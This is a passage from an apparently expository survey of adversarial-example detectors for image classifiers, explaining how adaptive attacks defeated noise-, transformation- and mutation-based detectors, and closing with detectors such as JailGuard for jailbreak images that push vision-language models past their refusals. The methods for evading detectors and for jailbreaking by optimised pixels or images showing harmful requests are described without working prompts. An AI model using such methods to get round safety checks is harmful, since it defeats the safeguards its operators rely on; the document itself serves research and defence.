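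The label is still "dog" after the noise is added. The two prediction vectors differ by about 0.23 in L1 distance, far below the 1.14 that feature squeezing required to flag an image on CIFAR-10. Comparing logits reveals changes that softmax hides. Meng and Chen raised the softmax temperature in MagNet for the same reason.

Roth and colleagues expected the shift to point to the true class because an adversarial image is so close to its original. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's change averaged only 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. They also found that adversarial images sit in a narrow cone surrounded by the region of the true class, so a random step sideways tends to lead back to that region. Noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but on average never made it the highest. Adding noise was therefore a good way to test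 whether a label was correct, though it was a poor way to correct the label by itself.

### The reported 99%

The main test used PGD from a static attacker, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (0.031) on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 (0.008) on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet, a large network, the detector flagged 99.1% of the altered images and 0.2% of the ordinary ones. Two smaller networks gave detection rates of 95.0% and 93.8%. On five ImageNet networks, the detection rate was at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The detection rates appear to include failed attacks, but few attacks failed.

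A second classifier, trained on the shifts, then predicted the original class. The WideResNet system with this classifier labelled 92.7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained version of the same network.

Roth and colleagues also compared their 99% on CIFAR-10 with the 55% that feature squeezing had achieved against BIM, a close relative of PGD. The 55% came from Xu and colleagues' paper, where BIM changed each pixel value by at most 0.008, about a quarter of the limit Roth and colleagues used. Their detector did better against stronger attacks than against weaker ones, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage over feature squeezing. Its lower false positive rate (under 1%, against about 5% for feature squeezing) has the opposite effect.

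The paper's results don't support the claim in its introduction that even an adversary aware of the defence could not evade the detector. In one test, the attacker knew the detector and looked for images that kept their wrong label, on average, over 100 draws of the same kind of noise. The detector caught only 71.4% to 81.3% of these images, depending on the network, at false positive rates of 2.8% to 4.5%.

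### Why that attacker was too weak

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a re-examination of thirteen published defences, explained what had gone wrong by rearranging the formula. Call the amount by which the predicted class leads class z the "lead". The shift is then simply the lead without noise minus the lead with noise. An image can get a large shift because noise destroys its lead, or because its lead was abnormally large to begin with and so has further to fall. These invented numbers show the pattern:

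| Image | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
| PGD | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| PGD made to withstand noise | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Adversarial, with an ordinary lead | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Noise easily reverses the misclassification of a low-confidence Carlini-Wagner image, as filters do. In a PGD image, the wrong class starts with an unusually large lead over the others. The informed attacker in Roth and colleagues' test made PGD images more resistant to noise, but the classifier was still abnormally confident about them, which the detector could pick up. An image of the kind in the last row would pass the detector, but nobody had looked for one.

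### Detection below the false positive rate

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, looked for such images within months. Their attacker knew the classifier and the detector completely. Each altered CIFAR-10 image had to receive a wrong class chosen beforehand, and its logits, both with and without noise, had to resemble the average for ordinary images of that class. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255, the same limit as in the original test. More than 99% of the images fooled the classifier, a ResNet-56, so failed attacks hardly affect these detection rates, all at a false positive rate of 5%:

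| Standard deviation of the noise | Static Carlini-Wagner | Attack made to withstand noise | Attack imitating ordinary logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

At every noise level, the detector flagged ordinary images more often than the images that imitated them.

Even the attack in the middle column, modelled on the one Roth and colleagues tried, evaded the detector far more often in one setting than in their tests. With noise of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only 3.6% of the attack's images. The networks and the details of the search differed, but an operator who relied on the published 71% would have greatly overestimated the detection rate.

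Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector by replacing its thresholds with a small neural network that uses an image's logits with and without noise to classify it as adversarial or not. The network did better than the original test against the static attack, especially with very little noise, where detection rose from 38.2% to 97.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. It still detected at most 1.6% of the imitating images at a false positive rate of 5%.

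Retraining the network on imitating images helped only until the attacker took the new detector into account:

| Detector, at a 5% false positive rate | Imitating images | Images made with knowledge of the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once on imitating images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds on fresh attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

In the study in the second row, Hosseini and colleagues made 1,000 new adversarial images against the current detector in every round and trained it to recognise them. The final version caught most of the older imitating images but almost none of those made against itself, so a high detection rate on earlier attacks did not predict how well the detector would do against the next one.

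They concluded that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but an experiment with one network, one dataset and one kind of trained detector cannot establish so broad a claim. Tramèr and colleagues noted that attackers find it hard to give an image the logits of another class when the classifier is adversarially trained. The noise test might therefore work better with such a classifier, but they left the question open.

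For standard classifiers, though, two independent tests agree that attackers can evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues used Roth and colleagues' code and the same distortion limit. They first altered each image only to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught 10%. It caught fewer because each extra kind of noise can raise its own false alarms, which forces the operator to loosen all the thresholds. When the attack also accounted for the noise, detection fell to 0%.

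The test may still hinder attackers with less access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) considers attackers who send images to the defended system and use its answers to train a copy of the classifier. Against them, the noise test improved on an undefended network by an average of 19.3% on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.32% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Part of the benefit on CIFAR-10 may arise because a flagged image gives the attacker no label to train on.

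### Two conditions that were meant to conflict

Yu, Hu and their co-authors, whose test of feature squeezing on ImageNet came up earlier, had a proposal of their own. They accepted that an attacker can make an image resistant to noise. Doing so, they argued, pushes the image deep into the region of the wrong class, and ordinary images are rarely so far from a boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore applied two tests:

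- The prediction must barely change under random noise. The detector computes the L1 distance between the prediction vectors with and without noise, as feature squeezing does with its filters, and rejects the image if the distance is too large.
- A deliberate attack must be able to change the label quickly. The detector attacks the image itself, counts the gradient steps until the label changes, and rejects the image if it needs too many. It counts separately for a randomly chosen target class and for any other class.

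The second test treats being easy to attack as a sign that an image is clean. This is counterintuitive, but it follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' account of why classifiers are vulnerable. Small changes to pixels add up when they are coordinated, but mostly cancel when they are random. In a linear model with n weights of equal size, coordinated changes typically shift the output √n times as much as random ones, or 388 times as much for a colour image 224 pixels square. An ordinary photograph can therefore lie very close to a decision boundary in a few directions and still withstand almost any random disturbance.

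Roth and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. The mean L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for ordinary images and 0.37 for PGD images.

The attacker thus seems to face a dilemma, because an image just across the boundary fails the noise test and one far across it takes too many steps to move back. Tramèr and colleagues noted that noise resistance alone had already failed as a defence. Counting steps would have stopped the attack that defeated it.

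Against static attackers on ImageNet, the combined detector caught at least 97.6% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate when the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.03. On the same images, feature squeezing caught 66.9% of those made with PGD and 30.4% of those made with Carlini-Wagner. With changes of up to 0.1, the combined detector's lowest detection rate fell to 57.0%, and feature squeezing's fell to 1.4%.

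Yu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the whole detector, chose a target class, and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which often left visible marks. The attack nearly always fooled the classifier. These are the detection rates on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%:

| Attack | Step size of the search | Noise test alone | Step count alone | Tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
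| PGD | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

The step-count column refers to a chosen target class. As the attacker got better at passing the noise test, more of the images failed the step-count test, as the designers had predicted. The worst combined result was 49%, where feature squeezing had caught almost nothing.

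Even if its reported results are accepted, this detector would have been hard to use. It flagged one in five ordinary images, and at a false positive rate of 10% its worst detection rate was 26.4%. It took about five seconds on an ordinary image, mostly because it kept attacking images whose labels would not change. Yu and colleagues also advised against using it on data like CIFAR-10, where their classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as on ImageNet and ordinary images lie comparatively further from a decision boundary.

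### Images that met both conditions

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the two conditions exclude each other. Under the original rules, they looked for altered images that fooled the classifier, withstood the noise and could be relabeled in few enough steps. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. An image that met both conditions often lay between an original picture and a confidently misclassified version of it.

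Logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, shows why such images should exist. Tramèr and colleagues observed that in this model, an image's distance from the boundary determines both the model's confidence and the image's resistance to noise. An adversarial image placed as far beyond the boundary as ordinary images of that class usually are will withstand noise just as well as they do and take just as few steps to relabel, so it will pass any test of these two properties that they pass. In a deep network, the two conditions would conflict only if the wrong-class regions near ordinary images had a different shape, for instance if they were too thin to hold an image at that distance. The results suggest that this is usually not the case.

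In Yu and colleagues' own attack, the term of the objective meant to keep the step count low stayed high throughout the search. They took this as evidence that the two tests were incompatible. But the search had to satisfy four aims at once, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the aim of fooling the classifier had dominated the other three. The term stayed high because the search had failed to find suitable images, which did exist.

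The detector's step count was also a poor measure of distance. PGD with an L-infinity limit normally takes steps of a fixed size, using only the sign of the gradient. In Yu and colleagues' version, the step size depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it is undecided. Yu and colleagues told the testers that this was intentional. Tramèr and colleagues thought that fixed steps would probably have made the detector more effective, but did not test this, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the published detector than against the idea behind it.

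### Rotated, shifted and mirrored copies

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) shifted and rotated the whole image instead of adding noise to each pixel. They combined shifts of up to two pixels in one of four directions with rotations by one of five angles (including zero), which gave 45 versions of each image. A small neural network used the logits for all 45 to decide whether the original was adversarial. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it detected nearly 99% of successful Carlini-Wagner images from attackers who didn't know about the detector. To resist attackers who did, Tian and colleagues chose the transformations at random, which gave a detection rate of around 70%.

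Unlike feature squeezing, this detector has to be trained on adversarial examples. It is also a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it along with the classifier, as Hosseini and colleagues did with their own detector.

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, made the same objection and left out the trained detector. A good classifier, like a person, should recognise a mirrored dog as easily as the original, so they compared the prediction for each image with the prediction for a single transformed copy, usually its mirror image. They flagged the image as adversarial if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two prediction vectors exceeded a single threshold.

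Most classifiers see mirrored images in training. Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without, and found no meaningful difference in detection. Their explanation is that such training teaches the network to label each version correctly, but separately. It does not require the two predictions to agree on an image that the network gets wrong.

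Mirroring the image gave ROC-AUCs of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.966 on ImageNet against static, untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. Enlarging the image by 5% worked almost as well, and changing its brightness curve worked slightly less well. Combining several transformations did not clearly improve detection.

### A lower temperature against informed attackers

The informed attacker in Bahat and colleagues' main test knew the transformation, the threshold and all other settings. An altered ImageNet photograph had to receive a chosen wrong class and score below a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 1%. The distortions are averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

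| Transformation | Temperature | Attacks that passed | L-infinity distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, static attacker | – | 2% | 0.049 |
| Slight enlargement | 1 | 97% | 0.079 |
| Mirroring | 1 | 100% | 0.072 |
| Small shift | 1 | 93% | 0.064 |
| Slight enlargement | 0.16 | 55% | 0.186 |
| Mirroring | 0.12 | 53% | 0.202 |
| Small shift | 0.15 | 84% | 0.125 |

At the ordinary temperature of 1, the informed attacker nearly always succeeded with changes that people could not see. Lowering the temperature stopped almost half the attacks when the copy was mirrored or enlarged. With mirroring, the images that passed had about ten times the L2 distortion of the static attacker's images, enough for people to see.

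MagNet had used temperatures of 10 and 40, so it may seem odd that a temperature far below 1 should help. Suppose only two classes matter and the wrong one leads by 5 logits in the image as received:

| Lead of the wrong class in the mirrored copy | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same label) | 0.28 | 0.0002 |
| −1 (different label) | 1.27 | 8.33 |

A low temperature hides the small changes in confidence that MagNet's high temperatures were meant to expose, but it greatly raises the score when the label changes. Bahat and colleagues explained that a low temperature makes the attacker's task harder because the score then depends on the few highest-ranking classes.

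This is the best result against an informed attacker among these detectors, but it is open to doubt. An image that the classifier confidently misclassifies in both orientations scores near zero at any temperature, so the protection depends on such images requiring a lot of distortion. Tian and colleagues mentioned earlier work by Athalye and Sutskever, who had made adversarial examples that keep their wrong label when rotated or enlarged. The table doesn't show whether the attacker needed the larger changes or merely failed to find smaller ones, the same ambiguity that misled Yu and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues did not include this detector among their thirteen, so it lacks the kind of re-test that overturned the results of the other two.

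The protection also seems limited to targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as a success, the informed attacker's images had an average L-infinity distortion of 0.076, which Bahat and colleagues said people could not easily see. They considered untargeted attacks less interesting on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar breeds of dog. That is fair if the attack only changes one terrier into another, but an untargeted attack can also cause worse mistakes.

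### Altering the network instead

A detector can also alter the classifier instead of the image. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) borrows a method from software engineering, where testers introduce small changes into a program to check whether their tests detect them. The detector makes many slightly changed versions of the network, called mutants, and runs the image through them. It records the share of mutants that assign a different label from the original network's, then uses a statistical test to determine whether that share is too high for an ordinary image. Feinman and colleagues' dropout method is similar but measures the variance of the outputs instead of counting changed labels.

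*Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, a related paper from earlier in 2018, applies the mutations to the image, as other detectors in this family commonly do. In both versions, an image close to a boundary should change its label more often than one further away. As with added noise, an adversarial image that is as far from the boundary as ordinary images are should therefore be hard for either version to recognise.

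### Mistakes without an attacker

Classifiers also get some unaltered images wrong. Bahat and colleagues found that mirroring these images, like mirroring adversarial ones, tends to change the prediction. They proposed comparing the predictions before and after mirroring to detect both kinds of mistake, so that a system could decline to answer when its prediction looked unreliable.

For natural errors they added a small neural network, which they had avoided in the adversarial case because an attacker might exploit it. It takes the highest logits for the original and for five copies: mirrored, with a changed brightness curve, with changed contrast, in greyscale and slightly blurred. They compared it with the simple divergence score and with an even simpler baseline, the classifier's highest probability. The figures are ROC-AUC values for telling wrong answers from right ones, using standard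 classifiers:

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Divergence score | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Trained network | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

STL-10 and CIFAR-100 are small-image datasets with 10 and 100 classes. The divergence score finds natural errors much better than chance, but hardly better than checking how confident the classifier is. On two classifiers that had received additional adversarial training, it did slightly worse than that check. But with static adversarial images, an attacker can raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. When Bahat and colleagues did this on ImageNet, the classifier's highest probability became a much poorer guide, while the divergence score still separated the images almost perfectly.

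Disagreement between two predictions is thus a sign of error, with or without an attacker. The static adversarial images in these tests scored higher than most natural mistakes, so a very high score was some evidence of tampering, but an informed attacker can lower the score.

The ImageNet classifier in these experiments labelled 81% of ordinary photographs correctly, so among 100,000 photographs of which 100 are adversarial, it would make about 19,000 natural errors. If the detector flagged one in twenty of those errors, it would raise about 950 alarms, against at most 100 from attacks. Those 950 alarms would help someone who wants to know which labels to distrust, but they are false positives for someone looking for attackers. No threshold can remove them without also letting through the adversarial images that score no higher than they do.

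## Why the early results did not last

Attackers who knew about the detector beat feature squeezing, MagNet and most of the noise-based detectors, using a search designed for each one. The searches differed, but the detectors failed for the same reason. A detector adds one more condition for the attacker to meet, and finding an image that meets it is the same kind of problem as fooling the classifier alone.

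### One classifier with an extra answer

A classifier with N classes and its detector together form a classifier with N + 1 answers. The combined system returns the original classifier's label if the detector passes the image and "reject" otherwise. The attacker needs an adversarial example in the usual sense, a nearby image that gets a wrong label, except that the label can't be "reject". Carlini and Wagner built combined classifiers of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, their survey of ten detectors, and attacked them with the method they already used on undefended networks.

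To evade a prediction-inconsistency detector, the altered image x′ must get a wrong label while D(f(x′), f(t(x′))) stays below the threshold. In practice, x′ and t(x′) must usually receive the same wrong label with similar probabilities. Both predictions come from the same network, applied to two versions of the same picture, yet the detector would need f(x) and f(t(x)) to make different mistakes for no nearby image to meet both conditions. The designers also chose t to keep the labels of ordinary images unchanged, so t must preserve enough detail for the classifier to recognise an object, and an attacker can put the alteration in that detail.

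In a linear model, the distortion an attacker needs depends on which features the attacker changes. Suppose the right class leads by 10 logits and the attacker wants the wrong class to lead by 5, a change of 15 logits. One unit of L2 distortion contributes 3 logits if the attacker changes only features that the filter keeps, 4 if the attacker changes only features that the filter removes, and 5 with the best mixture of the two. The attack therefore needs 5, 3.75 or 3 units of distortion, respectively.

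| Attacker | Distortion | Gain in x′ | Gain in t(x′) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, uses the best mixture | 3 | 15 | 5.4 | The labels differ and the detector flags the image |
| Adaptive, uses only what the filter keeps | 5 | 15 | 15 | The predictions agree and the image passes |

The adaptive attacker needs about 1.7 times as much distortion. To make that factor much larger, the filter would have to remove nearly everything the classifier relies on, which would ruin the classifier's predictions on ordinary images.

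Real networks are not linear, but one defence in the survey behaved much like this. It blurred each image with a 3×3 average before classifying it. Blurring corrected 80% of the static attacker's low-confidence images, and high-confidence ones needed three times the distortion to stay misclassified. But an average filter is mathematically another layer of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier together, the distortion they needed did not increase.

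Different detectors also miss some of the same adversarial images. *Adversarial Example Defenses* combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. On CIFAR-10, 92% of the images made to pass Metzen and colleagues' detector also passed Feinman and colleagues' density test, and 51% passed a third detector. Images made to pass the density test passed the other two detectors less often, 18% and 21% of the time. Even so, an attack on all three at once always succeeded, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

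### How much harder each detector made the attack

The table divides the mean L2 distortion an attacker needed with the detector in place by the distortion needed without it.

| Detector | Attacker | Goal | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, two filters | Fully informed | Any wrong class | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| MagNet | Grey-box | Random wrong class | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Fully informed | Chosen wrong class | 1.8 | About 5 |
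| Trained detector (Metzen and colleagues) | Fully informed | Chosen wrong class | – | 1.3 |

These ratios cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the classifiers and the attack goals differed. Carlini and Wagner also did not know the parameters of the MagNet they attacked, which should have raised its ratio. Rounding hampered the attack on feature squeezing.

A ratio also does not show the absolute size of the change. Undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers fail at such small distortions that a fivefold increase still gives an L2 distortion of only 1.1. Changing every colour value by 8/255, a common limit in these tests, gives an L2 distortion of 1.74. Carlini and Wagner considered the images they made to fool the dropout detector imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and close to noticeable on MNIST.

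The dropout detector, which also compares predictions, held up best of the ten detectors in the survey. An attacker can't know which units will be missing, so the image has to fool nearly every version of the network. Carlini and Wagner found this about as hard as fooling a separately trained network that the attacker has never seen. They thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work, but most of the 2018 and 2019 detectors that added noise or random transformations to the image did not support this view.

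### Ten detectors, then nine defences, then thirteen

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against static, grey-box and fully informed attackers. Even against a static attacker, six did much worse than their designers had believed, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best copy the testers could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

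Fully informed attackers beat all ten detectors. Five detectors did not raise the distortion needed for a successful attack, and three raised it slightly. The dropout detector also showed that a failed attack can make a detector look stronger than it is. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They found that the attack's objective was poorly suited to their search method, and after they changed it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

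Another of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, which breaks an image down into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. On MNIST, the patterns that vary least contributed far more to adversarial images than to ordinary ones. The testers traced this to the image margins, which are almost always perfectly black in ordinary digits but slightly grey after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such margins.

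Most attacks search for adversarial images by following the classifier's gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that attacks often fail because the defence makes this gradient useless by rounding values, adding randomness or chaining many computations. Adversarial images still exist, but the attack does not find them. The paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against fully informed attackers. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

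Two of the defences used image transformations like those in the detectors. One offered a choice of filters, including bit-depth reduction. Its designers had reported more than 60% accuracy under attack for the best filters, but Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%. The other defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible, but that attack cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when an image had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as a success.

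The paper also lists signs that an attack has failed for lack of a usable gradient. One is a success rate below 100% when the attack can distort the image without limit. In Xu and colleagues' reply to their critics, such an attack succeeded on at most 68% of MNIST digits. But an attacker with no limit could replace a 3 with an ordinary picture of a 7, which the detector would pass about 96% of the time. The 68% therefore reflects a weak search rather than a strong detector. Athalye and colleagues' advice also weakens Xu and colleagues' point that the attack was slow, since a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

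Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences in 2020. By their count, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), noting that other researchers quickly refuted most papers that proposed a defence.

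Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and they report the result for every one. They beat all thirteen, and twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers had often either reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence or combined so many aims in one attack that the search achieved none of them well.

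The attacks did not reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. One defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and the testers had at first expected it to withstand attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. The testers doubted that a better attack would reduce these figures much further. They also warned designers against treating the new attacks as a standard test, because somebody can build a weak defence that stops any given attack.

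### What a detection claim implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to distrust very good detection results. Suppose a system with a detector is robust up to a distance ε around an image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε. Tramèr proved that this system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given an image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

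1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, return the label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, then x itself lies within the search range, so the search always finds an acceptable image. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the answer must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

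Nobody can run the second step on a real network, because the range contains far too many images to search. The proof still matters because the new classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Researchers know of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone, and there is evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers. Tramèr concluded that a detector claiming 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 should be as surprising as a classifier claiming 90% at 4/255, where the best result at the time was about 79%. This is a judgement, not part of the theorem, and strong detectors would be less surprising if somebody found a way to turn computation into robustness.

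Tramèr applied the test to fourteen published detectors. For most of them, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. Twelve of the fourteen implied a classifier better than any that existed. The results for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% accuracy at a distortion where the best classifier managed 30%. Four of the detectors discussed earlier were in the sample:

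| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity of 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The figure for feature squeezing is hard to reproduce. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier mislabelled nearly a third of ordinary photographs. Subtracting those errors, the detector's false positives and its missed attacks in the same way leaves 46%, below the best classifier's 54%. Tramèr may have used a more lenient measure of accuracy, but on these numbers feature squeezing would have passed the test.

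An implausible result is a reason to look for a stronger attack, but a plausible result can still be wrong. Roth and colleagues' detector passed the test, although informed attackers had already beaten it. The theorem also requires a true measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks that replace a patch of neighbouring pixels.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into an equally inefficient detector robust up to ε. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the distortion a system can withstand. Results from systems with guaranteed robustness closely match this. On CIFAR-10, one system without a detector guaranteed 39% accuracy at a distortion of 4/255, and another with a detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

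### What the static results are still worth

Some attackers don't know about the detector or can't study it. They might reuse images made for another system, and a static test estimates how many of those images a detector will catch. The estimate holds only for attacks similar in type and strength to those tested. Sharma and Chen, for example, beat feature squeezing with attacks that took no account of it.

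An attacker may also know the design but have little access. *Beware the Black-Box* asks whether defences that fully informed attackers have broken still help against weaker attackers, and measures how well nine defences work as such an attacker gains strength. The question is fair if the operator can limit access. Athalye and colleagues thought a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and training method and query the network.

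Added distortion can matter too, if it makes the alteration obvious. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues this about a detector that looks for suspicious series of queries instead of judging single images. An adaptive attack called OARS got past the detector, but only by adding so much noise that the paper considers the attack pointless. The paper also argues that any adaptive attack would need similar amounts of noise, but one attack is not enough to show that. Yu and colleagues drew the same kind of conclusion when their own search failed, but suitable images turned out to exist.

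### How designers test new detectors

Recent evaluation practice is mixed. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation must attack the detector directly, check that the images stay within the distortion limit, and report how often the attack succeeds. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together in its final evaluation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests against five families of static attack and an attacker who knows the detector.

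*USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its attack adds together the two aims of fooling the classifier and evading the detector, with no weight to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised Yu and colleagues' attack partly for lacking such weights, so a good result for the detector in this test could again mean that the attack searched poorly for adversarial images.

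Other designers mainly test their detectors by varying the attack or the dataset. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 image features, such as texture and edges, and tests simple classifiers on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images, including attacks absent from training. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate on ordinary images, then tests the detector on the same dataset, a different dataset and a different attack. These tests check whether a detector has learned only patterns specific to one attack, which was a weakness of trained detectors in 2017, but they do not measure how well it works when the attacker adapts to it.

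Some detectors still compare predictions. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes ten randomly altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how often the label changes and how much the network's internal representations vary. It combines these measurements with a network trained to recognise five types of attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, its ROC-AUC averaged 91.8%, ranging from 88.3% for geometric distortions to 96.1% for FGSM. It was 86.5% for an unfamiliar combination of PGD with rotation and scaling, and between 88.2% and 91.2% for adversarial images made using other networks.

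In most of these tests, the attacker knows the classifier completely; the exceptions use images made on other networks. None of the attackers tries to keep the predictions stable across the altered copies, so Boughdiri and colleagues' results apply to a static attacker, as Xu and colleagues' first results did in 2017. Boughdiri and colleagues acknowledge that new adaptive attacks remain a risk.

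## JailGuard, CIDER and MirrorCheck: the same comparison applied to jailbreak images

From 2023 onwards, several groups used similar comparisons to protect vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. Most wanted to catch jailbreak images, which get such a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. JailGuard compares a model's answers to several altered copies of an image. CIDER measures how well the image matches the user's question before and after noise removal. MirrorCheck, which was tested on a different attack, compares the image with a new one generated from the model's caption.

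### Two kinds of jailbreak image

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small connecting network converts the embedding into a form that a language model can use to write the answer. Developers train the language model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can use images as well as text to try to get around those refusals. Teaching a language model to handle pictures can also weaken its refusals, according to earlier research cited in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). Despite the shared names, this is a different team from the designers of feature squeezing.

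Some jailbreak images contain optimised pixel changes. The attacker runs a gradient search like the ones used against classifiers, but to raise the probability of a particular answer to a harmful question instead of a wrong label. One such image can work with many different questions. The attacker may limit the distortion to keep the image inconspicuous, but doesn't have to. In Yue Xu and colleagues' statement of the problem, the pixel values only need to be valid.

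Other jailbreak images show the harmful request openly, as text or pictures, rather than relying on hidden alterations, so that the typed question can look harmless. Software that reads text in images can find many of these, but it can't detect optimised pixels. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, calling the optimised-pixel kind adversarial perturbation and the open kind prompt manipulation.

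### JailGuard: comparing the answers to eight copies

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection*, started from the observation that jailbreaks are fragile. A slight change to the input often turns a harmful answer into a refusal, while the answer to an ordinary question stays much the same. They built JailGuard to detect this difference in both text and images, and published a journal version with a much larger test in 2025. For an image, it works like this:

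1. Make N altered copies of the image, normally eight, using operations called mutators.
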